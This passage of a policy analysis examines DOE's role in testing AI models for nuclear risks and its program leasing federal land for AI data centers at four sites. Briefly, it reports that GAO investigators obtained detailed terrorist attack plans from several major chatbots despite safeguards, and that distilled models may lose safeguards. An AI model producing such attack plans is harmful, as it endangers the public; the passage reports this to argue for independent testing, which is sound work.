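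When Deseret News (2026) asked whether the bill would slow innovation, Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio said that it was research and "not putting guardrails on" AI. His answer about small and foreign developers was less convincing. He predicted that testing the biggest companies' models would in effect test the others too, because many smaller models are trained on the big ones' answers, but a model trained this way can pick up the knowledge without the safeguards. A better reply is that the NNSA can test a foreign model whose parameters are public without anyone's permission, and the 2024 memorandum had already directed it to prepare for such models.

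The bill's main strength is its narrow scope, since it gives the NNSA only work that others can't do. The scope is also a limitation, because a nuclear program does not address biological weapons, which Biden's order singled out when it dealt with AI misuse.

Secrecy is a problem for any test of AI models' nuclear abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence, and the public would have to take much of a classified test on faith. The NNSA can't publish its questions or a model's answers, but it could publish which models it tested, how long that took and whether the company fixed the problems it found.

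### Where testing stands in late 2026

The Trump administration has for now ruled out mandatory licensing or clearance of AI models before release. Its executive order of June 2, 2026 authorizes neither, Tech Policy Press reported, and rejects "overly burdensome regulation", in the words of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, but not DOE, to develop classified tests of AI's hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for the most capable models, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

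Worries about delay shaped the order. Trump had refused to sign an earlier version in May, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the country's lead over China, and the final text gives the government only 30 days to review a model, according to PBS. The White House finished the framework in August but still had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September, so secrecy is a problem for companies and the public even where no nuclear information is involved.

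CAISI remains the main tester for other dangers. Its voluntary agreements cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all submitted models. In October 2026, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks that it had made through a partnership with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). So a private company and Commerce can do at least some of the chemical work without DOE in the lead.

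Outside testing is still needed. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that in November, investigators for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, got detailed attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the companies' safeguards. This supports independent testing in general more than it supports testing by DOE, because the investigators didn't work for a weapons laboratory.

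Under the defense act for fiscal 2026, DOE's NNSA may spend its AI money only on its nuclear security missions, according to the U.S. Code's *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration*. Outside bodies can use NNSA resources for national security AI if they pay the full cost and don't interfere with those missions, as summarized in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*. The NNSA can therefore test for nuclear risks on its own budget and do other national security AI work when outside bodies pay, but a broader DOE risk program would need money from elsewhere in the department. In April 2026, DOE's cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also launched a testbed for AI models used in running and planning the power grid, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore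 National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026).

None of the bills that would give DOE a larger role has become law. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and a 2026 draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn contains an evaluation program with nearly the same name, with mandatory participation and penalties. The ATOMIC Act went to the House Science Committee, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action after the bill's introduction on July 27.

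Until one of these bills passes, the NNSA relies on companies to voluntarily give it access to models they keep private. By June 2026 Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply chain risk after a dispute over the use of its AI in classified settings. It is unclear whether the dispute affected the NNSA's tests, but without a law like the ATOMIC Act, a company in such a dispute could stop submitting its models.

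## Should commercial AI data centers be built on Energy Department land?

The companies that help pay for AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge share those machines with DOE's scientists. Under a separate program, DOE is offering to lease land to companies for commercial data centers, which they would own and run for their own customers. The department has land to spare because nuclear weapons work needed large, remote sites. Its Idaho National Laboratory site alone covers 890 square miles.

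A developer that wins a lease can use secured federal land for decades. Some sites have transmission lines and water systems left over from weapons work, and some adjoin laboratories whose staff know reactors and supercomputers. In Idaho, DOE had already done extensive site studies and permitting work for new reactors.

DOE doesn't offer money or guarantee a grid connection. McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, explained that developers in Idaho would pay for everything from design to eventual removal, though they could apply separately to DOE's loan office. According to *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, an account of the Idaho briefing for bidders by the law firm Hogan Lovells, developers could not use the laboratory's internal power network or its federal water rights, and DOE would not supply a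 fiber connection.

### From Biden's order to Trump's

In 2024 DOE mostly studied how to power data centers. A working group of the energy secretary's advisory board made recommendations in July, and in December Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centers had used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7% to 12% by 2028. DOE was already leasing land for power plants. After a call for developers in March, it chose two solar companies to negotiate leases in Idaho, according to the Department of Energy's *Cleanup to Clean Energy Idaho National Laboratory Site*.

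President Biden combined the two ideas in Executive Order 14141, which he signed on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. The order required DOE and the Pentagon each to find at least three sites for large AI data centers. Developers would have to pay the full cost, bring enough new clean power to match their use, and meet high labor standards. They would also have to follow security rules and evaluate the national security implications of powerful models developed on the sites. The goal was to begin construction by January 2026 and have the data centers running by the end of 2027.

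Unlike Biden's general AI order, this one stayed in force for Trump's first six months. In April 2025 the Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) listed 16 possible sites and asked companies what they wanted to build there. The request cited Trump's January order on AI leadership, but its timetable was nearly identical to Biden's, with construction starting by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027. For examples of possible lease terms, it referred readers to the program that had brought the solar companies to Idaho.

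On July 23, Trump revoked Biden's order and told agencies to speed up permits for large data centers (Executive Order 14318). The next day DOE chose four of the 16 sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Tennessee's Oak Ridge Reservation, South Carolina's Savannah River Site and a former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. DOE could pick companies for them by the end of the year, according to its *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025).

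The Trump program kept Biden's basic arrangement, in which the government supplies the land and the developer pays for everything else. The biggest change was to the rules on power. DOE's solicitations favor nuclear and geothermal energy but also allow ordinary gas plants, which would have met Biden's clean-power condition only if they captured their carbon. The Oak Ridge solicitation has an appendix on workforce considerations, but DOE did not list labor standards among its announced criteria for judging bids.

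Limits on foreign ownership remain, but DOE's announcements include no requirement to evaluate models. Dropping that condition was probably a mistake. DOE needs a new law to make companies submit models for testing, but as a landlord it can require testing in a lease, and a company that objects can build elsewhere. The condition would have covered only models developed on DOE land, so the benefit would have been small, but there would have been little downside.

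CET's part seems to have been small. DOE's Office of Policy issued the April request and listed its director of infrastructure policy as the contact. The offices that controlled the land ran the solicitations. The Office of Nuclear Energy and DOE's Idaho office ran Idaho's, the Office of Environmental Management and the Office of Science ran Oak Ridge's, and Environmental Management ran Paducah's. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) credits the NNSA with all four solicitations, including Savannah River's, but DOE's own announcements credit it only with Savannah River's. CET may have commented on drafts, as a coordinating office would, but the announcements don't mention it.

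### What happened at Oak Ridge

On September 30, 2025, DOE invited proposals for AI data centers and energy projects on two plots at Oak Ridge (Department of Energy, *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, 2025). One was 95 acres next to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the other was 150 acres at the East Tennessee Technology Park, where the K-25 plant once enriched uranium for atomic bombs. FedScoop reported that DOE thought groups of companies might suit such complicated sites better than a single bidder.

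The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) came with a draft lease for the plot beside the laboratory. According to Sweetspot's *Request for Proposals*, a procurement website's summary of the files, the lease would run for 20 to 30 years, with options to renew. The tenant would pay for site preparation, utilities and the removal of its buildings, and would be liable for any damage or injury that its use of the land caused.

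Bidders had to arrange their own power. A questionnaire covered how much they would need over ten years, whether their supply could be interrupted and whether they could run outside the peak hours of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that serves the area. DOE could end the lease in a national emergency or if the laboratory's mission changed. This right protects the laboratory, but lenders are unlikely to welcome it in a project costing billions of dollars.

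DOE said it would judge proposals on technological readiness, financial viability and plans for getting permits. According to Sweetspot, the solicitation gave the most weight to the government's return and the bidder's finances, then to the bidder's organization and experience, and the least to the project itself and the plan for building it. Ranking the project and construction plan last is odd for a program meant to get data centers built quickly, though it makes sense for a landlord.

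The October briefing drew companies including AMD, Intel, Oracle and the power company NextEra, and DOE received proposals by the December 1 deadline. Akers (2025) told a National Academies audience in *Updates on AI/Data Centers and Advanced Reactors* that DOE planned to announce its choice in the first half of 2026. But in August, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department was turning the proposals down for now. A spokesman said DOE would concentrate on leases at Paducah and at Ohio's Portsmouth plant, which also once enriched uranium. He gave no other reason and did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

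### Where the four sites stand

The table gives the position at each site according to the latest announcements and reports, which date from July and August 2026.

| Site | Land offered | Bids due | Result | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | About 44,000 acres | November 7, 2025 | No selection announced | None announced |
| Oak Ridge | 245 acres | December 1, 2025 | Proposals turned down for now | None |
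| Savannah River | 250 to 450 acres, from about 3,100 | December 5, 2025 | Amentum chosen to negotiate a lease | 1 GW data center, about 2 GW of generation |
| Paducah | About 785 acres | January 30, 2026 | Brookfield and NextEra selected, lease unsigned | 1.8 GW data center, 2 GW of gas generation |

DOE expected to announce its selection for the Idaho site on December 19, 2025, but it appears not to have named a company. It also allowed later applications on a rolling basis. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) lists 44,000 acres on offer in Idaho, the figure used in the table, while Hogan Lovells reported about 100,000 from the briefing. Either figure is far more than the other three sites offered together, so a shortage of land can't explain the delay.

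Savannah River is a little further along. The NNSA (2026) chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, on July 20, but stressed that the choice was not a final lease award. Amentum still needs federal permits and has to pass safety and security reviews.

Paducah is the most advanced of the four. On July 29, DOE selected the investment firm Brookfield to develop and run the data center campus and NextEra to build its power supply, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The companies plan to invest over $100 billion, and DOE expects construction to finish in 2031.

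The data centers planned for the four sites total 2.8 gigawatts. In late August DOE was still working to complete the Paducah lease, and there is no sign that anyone had begun building a data center at any of the four sites.

Portsmouth was on the list of 16 sites but not among the four DOE chose in July 2025. It still got a data center project in March 2026, four months before Paducah, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). DOE now calls Portsmouth the model for the Paducah partnership. The Portsmouth lease was also unsigned in late August.

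### Reactors, laboratories and idle land

Supporters hope that data centers will pay for new reactors. AI companies need steady power, and DOE's sites have nuclear workers, safety records and, in Idaho, land that engineers have already studied. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Department Of Energy Solicits Proposals For AI Data Centers And Co-located Power* (November 2025) suggested that smaller reactors might do well in the bidding because they are quicker to build.

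So far, developers have chosen gas. NextEra's Paducah plans consist of gas plants and batteries, and Amentum's call for gas "bridging to" nuclear energy, with no date for the switch. The data centers do need power before anyone could finish a reactor, but once a gas plant is running and paid for, its owner has little reason to replace it. If DOE wants reactors, it should put a deadline for them in the Savannah River lease. Preparing a site also doesn't guarantee that a reactor will be built there. The Idaho tracts include the site of a planned NuScale reactor project that the company canceled in 2023.

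The argument for building near the national laboratories is that companies and scientists could share computers and test new cooling and power equipment together. Under Secretary Darío Gil said the Oak Ridge offer was a chance to "anchor their partnership" with the laboratories. This argument has held up worst in practice. Oak Ridge has the strongest laboratory for supercomputing and Idaho the strongest for reactors, but neither site has a developer. Paducah and Portsmouth, where DOE is concentrating its efforts, have no national laboratory. Savannah River does have one, so Amentum's project there could still test the idea.

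The argument about idle land is better. The Paducah plant closed in 2013, and its cleanup will go on for years. Few people would want houses or a school there, but a data center is more suitable because it employs a small number of people in a closed compound. The project would also bring tax revenue and about 8,000 construction jobs, though DOE expects only 600 permanent jobs, or one for every $167 million invested.

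But land that looks idle may have other uses. Part of the larger Oak Ridge plot lies in the Manhattan Project National Historical Park. The spokesman told Pounds that DOE had not yet decided on future missions for Oak Ridge, and that all three former enrichment sites were suitable for nuclear, power or other work. Three weeks earlier, DOE's *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State* (2026) had presented Oak Ridge as the next of the department's "American Energy Hubs", a program that also covers manufacturing. A lease of 20 or 30 years would rule out most of these alternatives.

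Contamination is a problem for developers as well as neighbors. DOE offers the land "as is, where is", so a company has to plan its construction around the cleanup. Savannah River, which made plutonium and tritium for weapons, still manages nuclear materials and waste. DOE says cleanup will continue during redevelopment. That is reasonable if the lease specifies who pays when builders find old contamination, since a dispute could delay both the cleanup and the data center.

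These sites also raise security questions that an ordinary industrial park doesn't, because thousands of construction workers and a commercial tenant's suppliers would come and go near sensitive work. DOE can keep the tenant's plot separate, and at Oak Ridge it reserved the right to enter the property and barred foreign-controlled bidders. These measures protect the government's work well, but they do less to protect what the tenant keeps in its own buildings, which could include some of the world's most valuable AI models.

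### Who pays and who decides?

A large data center can raise other customers' electricity bills if a utility builds plants and lines for it and spreads the cost among all its customers. DOE says its projects won't do this, because the developers will bring their own power and sell the surplus to the grid. Savannah River's plan includes twice as much generation as the data center would need. Paducah's plan leaves a much smaller margin. Its gas plants would produce 2 gigawatts for a campus that could use 1.8, and its 2.6 gigawatts of batteries can store power but not generate it. If a large gas unit broke down for a week, the campus would have to cut its use or draw on the regional grid.

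The contract will determine whether local customers are protected. Two local cooperatives, Big Rivers and Jackson Purchase, would supply power to the Paducah campus, but the Kentucky Public Service Commission has not yet approved their agreement. The commission should find out who pays if the campus opens late or uses less power than planned.

Water is a similar problem, though supply varies by site. Paducah has plenty, according to Perkins Coie. In Idaho, developers would have to buy water rights on the open market, which spares the laboratory's supply but moves water away from whoever was using it before.

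Critics also worry about favors to private firms. Smith (2026), in *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease*, reported that Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of roughly $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data center campus on a federally owned site in Ohio, apparently Portsmouth. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide which AI company would get the government-controlled power there, a decision that could greatly favor one company.

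DOE replies that it holds open competitions, and it did invite bids at all four chosen sites. But in the Paducah competition, it selected a developer and a power company, not the AI company that will eventually use the campus. The announcement also omitted the rent, so outsiders can't tell whether taxpayers are getting a fair price. DOE could answer much of this criticism by publishing the leases and requiring developers to disclose how they choose their tenants.

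Some officials see federal land as a way to bypass local consent, which sharpens the dispute over it. The Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) describes an administration trying to "overcome growing local opposition". The two counties that contain Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers, but these don't apply within the city, which has its own zoning. There is no evidence that the moratoriums influenced DOE's decision.

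At Paducah, by contrast, DOE has local utilities as partners, and Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky said that the local and state officials he spoke to were "strongly supportive". State regulators also keep some control over power wherever a project needs a local utility, because DOE said in its April 2025 request that it expected developers to comply with state and local electricity rules. Those rules don't give residents a say over noise, water or whether the data center should be there.

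### Does federal land save time?

Speed was the main reason for the program. Supporters argue that a developer can deal with one willing landowner instead of assembling many plots, and that DOE can speed up the federal environmental review. At the Idaho briefing, DOE said it would make liberal use of categorical exclusions, which exempt certain kinds of projects from a full review. In its solicitations, DOE expected preparation to take 6 to 18 months and building a data center to take one to two years.

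However, building on federal land also adds paperwork, because a lease from DOE can trigger environmental, historic preservation and hazardous waste laws that a developer might largely avoid on uncontaminated private land. The developer also has to negotiate with a department whose priorities can change, as they did for the Oak Ridge bidders.

Faster permits don't help much if the data center has to wait for electricity. Perkins Coie judged that grid connection and access to transmission were still the largest potential weaknesses of big new power projects, even with the government's support. A DOE lease doesn't provide either one. The Savannah River site has four medium-sized transmission lines and a 20-megawatt biomass plant, but the data center planned there would use 50 times as much power as that plant can produce. Amentum can avoid this problem by generating power on site, but a developer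 on private land can do the same.

Federal land has an advantage where it comes with high-voltage power lines. The Paducah and Portsmouth plants enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which took enormous amounts of electricity, and Perkins Coie reported that the Paducah site could support up to 3 gigawatts of generation. The power lines may be one reason DOE is concentrating on those two plants, but they can't be the only reason, because Oak Ridge also has high-voltage lines and DOE turned away the bidders there.

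DOE missed its first target, which was to begin construction by the end of 2025, and eight months later it was still negotiating leases. The Paducah campus is due to be finished four years after the data centers were supposed to start operating, although parts of it could open earlier. Private projects of this size also run late, so the delay doesn't prove that federal land is slower. A fair test would compare the date when Paducah first runs AI chips with the dates for similarly sized private campuses that developers began planning in late 2025. For now, the power lines at the old enrichment plants are a reasonable argument for leasing those sites, but there is little evidence that the other sites would save developers time.
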